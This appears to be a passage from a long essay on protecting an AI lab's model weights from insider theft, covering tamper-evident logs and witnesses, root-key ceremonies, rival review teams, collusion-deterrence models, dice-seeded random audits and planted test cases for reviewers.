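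A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown since the auditor last looked. Suppose she received a root when the log had three entries, R₃ = H(h₁₂, h₃). Overnight the engineer deletes entry 2 and inserts a harmless entry further down, so that the log has four entries once the analyst has closed the alert. The auditor asks for proof that the new root extends R₃. An honest lab could give her h₁₂, h₃ and h₄, and she could rebuild both roots from them. But the first two entries in the engineer's log are now the sign-in and the alert, and their combined hash is not h₁₂, so he has no set of hashes that fits both roots.

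Crosby and Wallach also designed a way to delete old entries under an agreed rule while proving that nobody deleted anything else. A lab that must erase staff data after a year could use this without letting an engineer pass off a selective deletion as routine. Processing speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since even in 2009 their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware took over the signing. *Right to History* (2026) proposes the same kind of tree for recording the actions of AI agents.

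### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can get around all of these proofs by keeping two logs. He shows the complete log to the insider-risk team, who remember the alert, and shows the board's auditor one that omits the copying. He only adds entries to each log, so each reader's inclusion and consistency proofs succeed. This is called a split view, and neither reader can detect it alone.

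Readers can detect a split view by comparing the roots they have received. If they find two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, they have proof of misconduct. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, lists such evidence, which third parties can check and nobody can forge, among its requirements for protection against split views. But readers make this comparison after they have relied on the logs, and busy people may not make it at all.

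A witness is a co-holder that makes the comparison in advance. It remembers the last root it signed, and when the operator presents a new one, it checks a consistency proof between the two and countersigns if the proof is valid. The technical specification *tlog cosignature* has readers look for countersignatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof. An honest witness will sign only one of two conflicting histories, because the operator can't give it a consistency proof leading from one to the other.

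Suppose a lab has five witnesses and readers require four signatures. Two conflicting histories would need eight signatures. Five witnesses who each sign once supply only five, so three of them must be dishonest and sign both histories. But the log stalls if any two witnesses are absent. If readers require three signatures instead, two histories need six, so one dishonest witness is enough, but it takes three absences to stall the log.

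| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed to approve two histories | Absences that stall the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

With n witnesses and a threshold k of more than half, it takes 2k − n dishonest witnesses to approve two histories and n − k + 1 absent witnesses to stall the log. Raising the threshold by one therefore increases the number of dishonest witnesses needed by two, but reduces the number of absences needed by one. A lab that wants protection against both has to recruit more witnesses, as the last row shows.

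During a stall the machines can keep recording, but readers should not yet rely on the new entries. A thief might cause a stall on purpose, so the lab should treat any stall as a security incident. The lab also has to make every reader require the same set of witnesses. If the auditor relies on one set and the board on another, the operator can show each set a different history without corrupting anyone.

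### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency applies these ideas to the web. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and one that makes a mistake or is hacked can certify an impostor. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, where site owners can search for certificates they never requested.

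The system has caught mistakes. In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. An authority belonging to Symantec had issued it during internal testing. Google would have had little chance of finding it if Symantec had kept the only record.

But a certificate can be in the logs for a long time before anyone notices it. Fina, a Croatian authority, issued a dozen unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The earliest dated from February 2024, but they came to light only in September 2025. Cloudflare missed them even though it offered customers a service that monitors the logs.

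Tamper-evident logs can also break by accident. In 2021 an apparent hardware error flipped a single bit in Yeti 2022, a certificate log that DigiCert ran. The contents no longer matched a root hash that DigiCert had already signed, so it had to stop adding certificates to the log. A forgery could have produced the same kind of mismatch. A lab needs a spare log and a written procedure for such cases, or its staff may learn to dismiss mismatches as glitches.

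The original design of Certificate Transparency is vulnerable to split views. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) gives a formal model in which a log operator can show different snapshots to different auditors. Valsorda, who works on newer transparency logs, explains that Certificate Transparency users check a log's signed promise to include a certificate, whereas users of the newer logs check a proof of inclusion and have stronger protection against split views. A lab with no existing log should copy the newer design.

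### The keys to the internet's root zone

A co-holder can also keep a key that the operator cannot act without. The root zone, the top level of the internet's naming system, tells computers where to find the servers for .com, .nl and so on. Digital signatures protect it, and they all depend on one private key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages this key under a contract from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names.

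The key is in tamper-resistant hardware at two sites, in California and Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside "crypto officers" to activate the hardware. No officer may have ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, which also helps run the root zone. Each officer keeps a physical key to an on-site deposit box containing a smart card. The policy prints the cards' PIN, 11223344, so security depends on who has the cards rather than on keeping the PIN secret.

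About four times a year, officers travel to one of the sites for a ceremony, watch the staff use the key and attest that they used it properly. Another seven outsiders hold shares of the key that unlocks the backups, and any five of them can restore that key together. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, these seven must prove every year that they still have their cards.

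Two ceremonies went wrong in 2020. Davies, who was president of PTI at the time, recounts in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that a safe would not open the day before the February ceremony, and that drilling into it took about 20 hours over two days.

The pandemic caused a more serious problem in April, when the officers could not travel. Four of them transferred their credentials to staff, who stood in for them while the officers watched online. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* reports that only seven people were in the facility and they produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that ICANN would not need another ceremony that year.

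While still planning, ICANN considered drilling open the officers' deposit boxes if it could not get their keys. Myasoedov objected on a public mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. On another list, Kisteleki (2020) joked in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that the officer's key was apparently "optional".

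Kisteleki had a point, because the boxes and the hardware are in the operator's building and the outsiders can't physically stop the operator from using the key. But they can make it very hard to use the key in secret. This fits the aim ICANN (2020) gave at a workshop, which was mainly to guard against undetected access. ICANN explained that it can replace a key it knows has been exposed.

Replacing the key is slow, however. The latest replacement took effect on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. JPRS had announced the new key's advance publication in January 2025. ICANN could presumably move faster in an emergency, with more disruption. An AI lab can't replace stolen weights at all, so any co-held key that guards them has to be one the lab can't bypass.

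IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of the root key without exceptions, which must include one for 2020 if the audits are annual. This is good evidence that staff follow the written procedures, but weaker evidence that outsiders constrain the staff, because PTI revised the procedures before the April ceremony to allow for the substitutes. A lab that copies this model should agree in advance who may suspend the outsiders' role, for how long, and who must be told.

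PTI's staff also choose the outsiders. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, these should be unpaid volunteers of good reputation. Officers become eligible for compulsory retirement after five years, but there is no limit for share holders. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists three of the seven share holders as serving since 2010. Nothing suggests that any of them has been dishonest, but a lab whose own security managers chose its co-holders would have trouble persuading a sceptic that they were independent.

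### Who should hold the copies

For an AI lab, the main candidates are a regulator, an insurer, a rival firm and a trustee, such as a law firm or university. They differ in how much they would care about a problem and in what else they might do with the information.

| Co-holder | Reason to check the record | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Has a legal duty, and can demand answers | May leak, or come under political pressure to misuse what it holds |
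| Insurer | Pays part of the loss after a theft | May search the record for grounds to refuse a claim |
| Rival firm | Gains if the lab's failings come to light | May steal secrets, or trade leniency if the lab holds its record in return |
| Trustee | Has a contract to do so | Depends on the lab's fees and loses little if it is careless |

A mixture seems better than five of any one kind, because the same threat or favour is less likely to work on all of them. An insurer whose policy covers theft comes closest to the final watcher that Hurwicz described, because a theft would hurt it directly. A rival has the strongest reason to look but should never see the contents.

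A witness doesn't have to see the log's entries. In the example in *tlog cosignature*, a witness signs a log's name, the number of entries and a single root hash. A rival who obtained these for a lab's log would learn little beyond how busy the lab's systems were. Individual entry hashes are riskier, because someone who suspects that a particular researcher opened a particular file could hash that guess and look for a match. The lab can prevent this by adding random data to each entry before hashing it.

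If the engineer deletes entry 2, witnesses who hold only hashes can prove that the log has changed, but they can't tell what the entry contained. Recovering it requires a full copy stored somewhere he can't reach. Full copies of an insider-risk log contain staff messages, file names and details of open investigations, so each copy is another target for spies and another risk to employees' privacy.

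Encrypted copies are a reasonable compromise. A trustee can store the copy while other parties hold shares of the key, as with the root-zone backups. With a five-of-seven scheme, losing any three shares makes the copy unreadable, so somebody has to check every year that the holders still have theirs. Schneier and Kelsey's design also uses different decryption keys for different kinds of entry, which would let a regulator read the records of administrator activity without reading anyone's messages.

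For most labs, several witnesses could hold roots and one trustee could hold an encrypted copy. Vendors may instead offer a blockchain, in which many computers agree on each new entry. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that a blockchain adds delay and requires a network of participating machines. A lab that already has five named witnesses would probably gain little from one. Whether to publish roots to everyone is a separate question that depends partly on what outsiders could learn from them.

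### An unaltered record may be incomplete

All of this protects entries after a machine has written them, but it can't show that the machine recorded every event. If the engineer leaves a server out of log collection, every proof will still succeed and the witnesses will sign a record that omits the theft. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that the machines reporting events behave correctly when they report them, but not necessarily afterwards.

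A lab can reduce this risk by recording the same event in two places under different administrators. If the file store logs that forty gigabytes left it and the network equipment logs the same transfer, a thief has to suppress both records. Each server can also send a numbered signal every minute, so that any interruption leaves a gap in the numbers. The lab can compare the list of servers it pays for with the list of servers that send logs. None of these checks will reveal a server or an account that is missing from every list.

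A log that can't be rewritten preserves false entries as well as true ones. The analyst's note that the copying was "expected work activity" would stay in the log exactly as she wrote it. Because she can't quietly revise her explanation, a later reviewer can compare it with the entries for the transfer and the alert, though this helps only if someone reads the log.

Software can check consistency proofs around the clock, and co-holders should run their own copies of it instead of relying on the lab's. A person has to decide what to do when a proof fails. If the witnesses' contract requires them to report problems to the head of security, he can suppress the report, so they also need a way to report directly to the board or a regulator.

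Witnesses count separately toward a threshold only if corrupting one does nothing to corrupt another. If five witnesses rent servers through the same cloud account, anyone who controls that account can corrupt all five. Five consultancies that depend on the lab's fees may be little better. The lab should also need its current witnesses' signatures to replace any of them. Otherwise an executive can replace an uncooperative witness with a friendlier one.

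## Having rival teams check each other

The analyst's note about her friend may be in a log that she can't change, but somebody still has to read it. If her manager reads it, somebody has to check the manager. A lab can instead give the job to another team at the same level. The insider-risk team reviews what the identity administrators do with their accounts, and a separate review team checks the alerts that the insider-risk team has closed. The administrators hold the review team's records, so its members can't quietly drop a case.

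A reviewer checking the analyst's alert would see the copied files and ask her which project needed them. If he was also her friend and let it go, the administrators' records would show that he approved the closure without opening the underlying data. This arrangement applies Hurwicz's circle of three guards to a company, so it is open to Strulovici's objection that the guards may collude. Most of the design work aims to make that collusion harder.

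### Madison's argument

James Madison made the best-known case for mutual checks in Federalist 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution. He wanted each branch of government to have the legal means to resist the others, and its members to have a personal motive for doing so, because he did not count on officials being virtuous. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also thought members of one branch should depend as little as possible on the others for their pay. Because he expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, he defended splitting it in two.

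A lab can copy much of this. It can guarantee the review team access to the logs, even if the head of security objects, and fund the team from a separate budget. It can also split the most powerful team, which is often the one that both stores the logs and writes the detection rules.

The motive behind Madison's checks is harder for a lab to copy. Ambition leads officials to defend their own powers, so the insider-risk team will protest if the administrators cut its access. But a theft of model weights takes no power away from the team, so ambition alone gives it little reason to look for thefts. Madison also regarded these checks as a supplement to elections, which a lab doesn't have.

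### Making it an offence not to check

Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, give people a motive to check each other by punishing those who don't. In their model, the members of a group form a circle, and each can audit the neighbour on one side. In the first round, the auditor checks whether the neighbour behaved as the group had agreed. In later rounds, the auditor checks whether the neighbour carried out the previous audit. An audit gives only a rough signal, good or bad, and the neighbour receives a fixed penalty if the signal is bad. After each round, the process continues or ends at random.

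Suppose a member of staff can save $2,000 worth of effort by skimping on her work, and an auditor can save $1,000 worth by skipping an audit. When audited, people who did their job get a bad signal 10 per cent of the time and people who skimped get one 60 per cent of the time, so skimping raises the chance of a bad signal by 50 percentage points. A bad signal cuts the person's bonus by $10,000. To deter staff from skimping, the first audit must happen at least 40 per cent of the time, since 0.4 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $2,000. To deter auditors from skipping audits, each round must have at least a 20 per cent chance of leading to another, since 0.2 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $1,000.

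In general, an auditor will carry out the audit if q × d × P ≥ c, where q is the chance of another round, d is the added risk of a bad signal if the auditor skips the audit, P is the penalty, and c is the cost of the audit. Because q must be less than one, the scheme can work only if d × P is greater than c.

In the example, each piece of work leads to only half a round of audits on average. The scheme works because the series has no fixed end, so no auditor knows that he is the last. The penalty can also stay the same from round to round, whereas the rewards in Strulovici's chain have to keep growing. The two results are compatible because Levine and Modica's auditors decide only whether to audit, and can't sell a finding to the neighbour or invent one.

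The penalty limits what the scheme can deter. Even if an audit were certain, the expected penalty for cheating would be only $5,000. In the example, honest people also lose about $1,000 each on average, half in effort and half in undeserved penalties.

Levine and Modica require at least three members, because two people who repeatedly audit each other will agree to stop. The whole group is also tempted to cancel the audits once the work is over, since audits use resources and can't change what has already happened. The scheme lasts only if the members can't easily meet as a group and cancel it. Levine and Modica's extreme example is a group whose members smash their phones with a hammer after the first meeting. Three team heads who have lunch together every week could easily cancel the audits.

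Peer discipline can also enforce a rule of silence. Levine and Modica quote Frank Serpico, a New York police officer who testified in 1971 that honest officers could not act against corruption without fearing ridicule or reprisal from their colleagues. Levine and Modica think that officers who fail to report an informer to the others probably face reprisals too, though they say they base this partly on films about police corruption.

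### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose each of two teams has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, and a theft stays hidden only if both are. If the chances are independent, the risk that both teams are corrupt is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Now suppose that both report to the same executive, who has a 2 per cent chance of corrupting them both. That risk rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025, or about 2.2 per cent, roughly nine times as high.

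| Number of teams | All corrupt, no shared superior | All corrupt, shared superior | At least one corrupt, no shared superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 14.3% |

A third team under the same executive lowers the risk only from 2.2 to 2.0 per cent, and adding more teams cannot bring it below 2 per cent. Each new team also gives a spy another target, and the last column shows how fast the risk from spies grows. The percentages are invented, but a lab can replace them with its own estimates.

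Stiffer penalties may not make up for a lack of independence. In Khalil and Lawarrée's (2006) model, an auditor can be useless if his independence is fairly easy to compromise, even when the penalties for fraud are very severe.

### Managers, careers and access

Any two teams in a company share a boss at some level, often the chief executive. The review team can avoid this by reporting to a committee of the board, as the team that audits a company's internal controls normally does. The head of security should have no say in the review team's budget or pay.

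Career paths are harder to separate. The people best able to review a security team have often worked in one, and a reviewer who hopes to go back will not want to make enemies there. A lab could bar reviewers from joining any team they have reviewed in the past two years, though this would put off some good candidates.

Levine and Modica add that a group should choose as auditor whoever suffers least when the audited person is punished. If the insider-risk team's tools stop working whenever the lab suspends an administrator, that team will be reluctant to report one. The lab needs enough spare administrators to keep the tools running when it suspends one.

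Each team should see enough to judge the team it reviews, but should not be able to do that team's work. Here is one possible division.

| Team | Reviews | Needs to see | Should not be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-risk team | Identity administrators | New accounts, changes to groups, password resets, uses of break-glass access | Create or change accounts |
| Review team | Insider-risk team | Closed alerts, the activity behind them, exceptions to detection rules | Close alerts or edit rules |
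| Identity administrators | Review team | Which records each reviewer opened, and how each case ended | Read the contents of case files |

An administrator who can reset a reviewer's password can log in as that reviewer and read the case files, so the lab should require a second approval from the review team for any such reset.

The teams will sometimes disagree about a case. Strulovici notes that using two or more monitors at each level may make collusion harder, but someone then has to decide between their findings. A circle of three has no neutral member, because each team reviews one of the others and is reviewed by the third. Someone outside the circle should therefore decide, such as a board member with her own technical adviser, under rules the lab wrote before the dispute began.

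### Rewarding a team for exposing its rival

A lab could also pay reviewers to expose each other. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) consider two reviewers who would both take bribes. Suppose a researcher would lose $1 million if either reviewer exposed him, so he would offer them at most $500,000 each. The lab sends both reviewers at the same time. If their reports differ, it pays $600,000 to the one who has proof and imposes a penalty worth $600,000 on the other. The table shows what the first reviewer gains or loses.

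| First reviewer | Second reviewer reports the theft | Second reviewer hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the theft | $0 | $600,000 |
| Hides it | −$100,000 | $500,000 |

Each reviewer does better by reporting the theft, whatever the other does. Both therefore report it, and the lab never has to pay the reward. But the reward has to stay below $1 million, or the researcher could gain by arranging for one reviewer to expose him and splitting the reward with them.

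Two full reviews of every case would be expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether the lab could send a second reviewer only sometimes, after the first has found nothing. They find that no penalty prevents bribery if the second reviewer always knows he is second, or never knows, because when everyone expects the others to take the bribe, nobody expects to suffer the penalty. The lab can solve this by telling him only sometimes that he is second, without the researcher knowing whether he has been told. When he knows he is second, he also knows that the first reviewer lied, so he can collect the reward.

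If the second reviewer comes in half of these cases and learns his position in half of those, a reward of $900,000 works as long as the penalty is worth more than $2.1 million. Kofman and Lawarrée concede that the impossibility result depends closely on their limit on rewards.

The scheme depends on the two reviewers being unable to communicate. Kofman and Lawarrée consider this reasonable for a government or large corporation with many supervisors to choose from, but an AI lab has far fewer, and they may sit in the same office. They also warn that repeated dealings make collusion more likely. The model assumes that a reviewer can't falsify evidence without the suspect's help, so a lab should limit the rewards to contradictions that can be proved from the protected log, such as an alert marked harmless when the underlying data show an unexplained transfer.

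Kofman and Lawarrée suggest their scheme for organisations that can't easily use outside auditors, such as the American tax service, which isn't allowed to show tax returns to outsiders. Where outsiders are available, a mixture of internal and external auditors may be better. Their earlier paper, *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are costly but don't collude. The best contract may involve calling in the external auditors at random. The model's external auditors are honest by assumption, so it is no evidence that real ones are. Harsh penalties also have a drawback in the model, because a manager with more to lose will offer the auditor a larger bribe.

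### Evidence from customs services and armies

Governments that have tried mutual checks have had mixed results. Some with corrupt customs services have hired private firms to inspect goods before shipment, so they can compare the firms' reports with those of customs officers. In *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga estimated the effect on fraud in three countries. Fraud fell in the Philippines, rose in Argentina and did not change significantly in Indonesia. This fits their theoretical model, in which adding the private inspector can reduce or increase fraud.

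Dequiedt, Geourjon and Rota-Graziosi (2012) model preshipment inspection in *Mutual supervision in preshipment inspection programs* and conclude that fighting corruption and modernising the customs service are inconsistent goals for such a program. A lab should probably be equally wary of asking its review team to train the people it reviews or build their tools.

Rulers who fear their own armies often set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias as rivals, a practice known as counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018) studied it in *Preventing Coups d'état*, using data on security forces in many countries over time and sixteen case studies, and found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. This matters because nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

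But counterbalancing does not deter soldiers from attempting coups, as De Bruin explains in an interview, Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*. It may even provoke attempts, which De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, attributes to the regular army's resentment of rival forces. In a hypothetical case, if counterbalancing cut the success rate from one half to one third but raised the number of attempts by half, rulers would be overthrown as often as before.

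An earlier study, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, predicted that rival forces would work by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. De Bruin found that they work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. If the same is true in a lab, giving at least one team a reason to refuse a corrupt deal may matter more than keeping the teams from talking to each other, which Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme requires.

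Armies are a poor comparison for labs. A coup happens in the open, but nobody will notice a wrongly closed alert unless they look for it. Reviewers can only report what they find, not stop it by force as soldiers can. Rulers counterbalance to keep themselves in power, while a lab may need protection from its own chief executive. Counterbalancing may also deter coup attempts better than it appears to, because rulers who expect a coup have more reason to use it.

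The resentment probably does carry over. A security team may see a new rival as an accusation, and some of its members may stop cooperating or leave. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on research that finds timing essential when rulers take such precautions. A lab would probably meet less resistance if it created the security and review teams together, before anyone was under suspicion.

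### How rival teams fail

Rival teams may drift into an unspoken truce. Each learns that serious criticism brings serious criticism in return, so both report only trivial findings. One sign is that serious findings become rarer on both sides at about the same time. Another is that the reviewed team edits reports before they are filed. A lack of findings is weaker evidence, since honest teams also produce few.

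The opposite failure is a feud. Naked Capitalism's *How can small groups put a stop to bad behaviour?* (2011) describes experiments in which people who could punish each other repeatedly took revenge. A lab should compare the dates of accusations. Complaints against the review team are probably retaliation if they tend to arrive soon after its reports and the outside arbiter rejects most of them. The arbiter should hear such complaints separately so that they can't delay the original case.

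Rivals may also hoard information. The insider-risk team might notice an odd sign-in while the administrators notice an odd password reset, and if neither tells the other, both may miss an intruder. De Bruin similarly notes that counterbalancing can make an army less effective. Signs of hoarding include data requests that take weeks and incidents where one team turns out to have had the missing evidence. It helps if every team's systems write to the same protected log, with access rules that don't depend on another team's goodwill.

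A shared boss can stop rival teams from checking each other, even if both teams are honest. Peter Williams supervised Trenchant's inquiry into thefts he had committed, and a second team would have helped little if it had also reported to him. A lab should be concerned if one executive edits both teams' reports, if a team loses staff after criticising a favoured project, or if both team heads earn bonuses for the same product launch.

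### What the lab still has to trust

With three well-separated teams, the lab no longer has to trust any one of them completely. It must still trust that they will not all collude, and that the team reviewing a dishonest one will look hard enough to notice the dishonesty. It must also trust the arbiter, who can protect a team by always ruling in its favour.

The lab has to place the most trust in whoever can reorganise the teams. An executive who can replace the review team's head, or merge the team into the security department, can end the rivalry without bribing anyone. The lab can require the board's consent for such changes, but then it has to trust the board to ask why the executive wants them.

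## Reviewing at random and planting test cases

Rival teams are expensive to staff, but a lab can get some of the same protection for less money with random checks. Each month, it picks a few of the analyst's closed alerts at random, and someone else reinvestigates them from the underlying data. The analyst can't predict which ones will be picked, so she risks being caught if she closes her friend's alert, even though no permanent supervisor rereads her work.

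Random sampling also lets a lab add many levels of review with little extra work. Suppose a lab reviews 500 cases a month, rechecks a tenth of those reviews, rechecks a tenth of the rechecks, and so on indefinitely. The total is 500 + 50 + 5 + 0.5 + ..., or about 556 cases a month, so the rechecks add only 11 per cent to the work. The fourth level gets one case every two months, which an outsider could handle in a day or so. But each reviewer still needs a reason to check carefully.

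### How much a small sample deters

A selfish person refrains from an offence if p × F > G, where p is the chance that the lab catches and punishes him, F is what he then loses, and G is what he gains. Suppose p is 5 per cent. An administrator who would lose a job worth $80,000 then faces an expected loss of $4,000, far more than reading a colleague's messages is worth to him. But to deter a $5 million theft of model weights, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million.

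The chance of catching an improper session depends on the size of the sample. Suppose a lab has 10,000 sessions of privileged access a month, five of them improper, and reviews 500 at random. Each improper session has a 95 per cent chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that all five do is about 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. That leaves a 23 per cent chance of drawing at least one. Over a year, with 60 improper sessions, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

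If reviewers open n of N sessions at random, and k of the N are improper, the chance that they open at least one improper session is about 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ. This is also the chance of catching one if reviewers recognise every improper session they open. If they recognise only a share d of them, the chance of catching one is about 1 − (1 − d × n/N)ᵏ. With d at one half, the yearly figure in the example falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

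| Improper sessions | Caught within a year if reviewers recognise all | Caught within a year if reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in the whole year | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1 a month | 46% | 26% |
| 5 a month | 95% | 78% |
| 20 a month | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The 95 per cent is the lab's chance of finding at least one offence, not each offender's chance of being caught. If five people each misuse their access once a month, each has a 46 per cent chance of being caught over the year. Someone who does it only once has a 5 per cent chance, and the lab would have to review nine sessions in ten to raise that to 90 per cent.

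Random review is therefore likely to expose habits but miss a single theft. A lab can partly compensate by reviewing every session of the most dangerous kinds. If it had 100 break-glass sessions a month, it could review all of them and draw the other 400 reviews at random from the remaining 9,900 sessions. The chance of review for those sessions would fall only from 5 to 4 per cent. The lab still needs the random reviews, because without them staff would learn which kinds of session nobody reviews.

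### Drawing the sample with dice

A reviewer who chooses her own sample can leave out her friends' sessions. Letting a computer choose doesn't prevent this if she can rerun the program. Each session has only a 5 per cent chance of being selected, so one more run would usually remove it.

In a risk-limiting audit, election officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count and keep sampling until they either have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot. In Colorado, which has audited elections this way since 2017, people roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit number called a seed. A published program turns the seed into a list of ballots to inspect, and anyone can run the program with the same seed and get the same list.

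A lab could adapt this by numbering its sessions from 1 to 10,000 at the end of the month and sending a hash of the list to the witnesses who already hold its log hashes. After the hash is sent, someone rolls the dice to produce a seed while a witness watches. A program hashes the seed together with 1, then with 2, and so on, and converts each result into a session number until it has 500 different ones. The witness can repeat the calculation and check that the reviewers opened exactly those sessions. The same seed can also assign a reviewer to each session, so that nobody can arrange to review a friend's session.

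The lab has to fix the list of sessions before anyone knows the random seed used to draw the sample. Otherwise, an engineer could renumber the sessions so that his own were left out. The lab also has to decide in advance which dice roll counts. If the person in charge can discard a roll because a die fell off the table, he can keep finding faults with rolls until he gets a sample he likes.

Colorado makes its seed public immediately, but a lab should probably give its seed only to the witnesses and reviewers. An engineer could use a public seed to work out that his session was in the sample, then prepare an excuse or approach the reviewer.

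### Tests to which the lab knows the answer

Random selection achieves nothing if the reviewer doesn't read the sessions. In the example, an improper session appears in the 500-session sample only about once every four months, so a reviewer who marks everything as clean will nearly always be right. Simple changes to her pay won't help. If the lab pays her for each violation she reports, she can invent them, and if it pays her the same for every report, she has no reason to read anything.

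Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010 working paper, published in a journal in 2012) solves this by sometimes planting errors for the monitor to find. Ann owns a restaurant, and Bob's job is to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Ann sometimes secretly takes money out. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. He can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

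A lab can test its reviewers by planting staged violations, such as having an administrator copy a dummy file to a laptop. Suppose a tenth of the sessions a reviewer receives are planted, and reading a session properly takes effort she values at $10. The lab pays her $20 for correctly reporting a clean session and $180 for correctly reporting a planted one.

| What the reviewer does | Expected pay | Effort | Net gain per session |
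|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the session and reports the truth | $18 + $18 | $10 | $26 |
| Always reports "clean" without reading | $18 | $0 | $18 |
| Always reports "violation" without reading | $18 | $0 | $18 |

Reading a session pays better than always reporting "clean" as long as the share of sessions that are tests, multiplied by the reward for spotting one, is greater than the cost of reading. Here the expected reward is 0.1 × $180, or $18, and reading costs $10. If only 1 per cent of sessions were tests, the reward would have to be above $1,000. Rahman notes that payments must grow without limit as the staged violations become rarer, so a lab with a fixed budget for rewards can't make its tests as rare as it likes.

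If Bob finds a mismatch on a night when Ann took nothing, someone else has stolen the money, but under the contract Ann doesn't pay him for reporting it. Rahman can ignore this case because the workers in his model follow instructions once the payments are right. A lab would need to handle it, and should use the protected log to check every reported violation that it did not stage, then pay the reviewer for those it confirms.

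Rahman also argues that the regress can end. Suppose the reviewer finds a shortcut, such as reading only the list of copied files. If some test would expose the shortcut, the lab can use that test to discourage it. If no test would, the shortcut produces the same reports as a full review whatever the staff do, so it catches the same violations and the lab has no reason to forbid it. The same argument applies if she then finds a shortcut within the shortcut. As long as she has a finite number of options, the process ends with a way of reviewing that is good enough and that she has no wish to abandon.

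Alchian and Demsetz instead proposed making the monitor the owner. Rahman objects that an owner who pays wages according to his own reports has a reason to deny that people worked. In Rahman's contract, the monitor can be an ordinary employee, and the owner only has to stage the violations and keep them secret.

Rahman gives many examples of similar tests. The American airport security agency superimposes images of bombs on baggage scanners' screens, and government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the patrols. Police internal-affairs officers have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly selected patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand in the wallets with all the cash. These examples show that organisations can run such tests, but not how well the tests work.

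Planted tests also let the lab estimate d, the share of improper sessions that reviewers recognise. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 tests, the best estimate is 50 per cent, though the true figure is plausibly between about 35 and 65 per cent. For the lab with five improper sessions a month, the chance of catching at least one in a year would then be between roughly 65 and 86 per cent. The estimate is too high if the tests are easier to spot than real offences, for instance if they all use the same dummy file. Tests modelled on past incidents would be more reliable.

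### If someone gives away the tests

The administrator who copies the dummy file knows that the session is a test. If he tells the reviewer, she can report that session, mark all the others as clean and earn $36 a session without reading any of them. Rahman concedes that his contracts don't prevent this. He offers a different set of payments that gives the administrator no reason to share the secret for free, but the reviewer could still buy it from him. Rahman says that adding another worker makes it possible to prevent such deals.

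Strulovici raises a more serious problem. The organiser of the tests may collude with the people involved. He thinks Rahman's method suits repeated tasks such as airport screening, provided that violations are easy to fake, the organiser is bound to pay as promised, and the organiser can't collude with anyone. At a lab, the organiser might be the head of security, who could warn a reviewer he wants to protect that a test is coming, or tell her that a friend's real theft is a test she should leave alone.

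Another method, which doesn't require the lab to stage anything, is to give the same session to two reviewers at once and pay them only if their reports agree. But Strulovici points out that the reviewers can settle on an answer in advance, and that whoever collects the reports can secretly help them do it. If both always report "clean", they always agree. A planted test is harder to defeat this way because the correct answer doesn't depend on the other reviewer's report.

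### Experiments in Gujarat, Indonesia and Brazil

No public experiment has tested random review on the security staff of an AI lab. The closest evidence comes from governments, which have tried it on auditors and local officials.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particulates, when 59 per cent did, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different system. The trial covered 473 plants, of which 233 came under the new rules, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development projects.

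Under these rules, each plant received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, according to the research network J-PAL, and the auditors knew this. If an auditor falsifies ten readings under such a scheme, there is an 89 per cent chance that a college will repeat at least one. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

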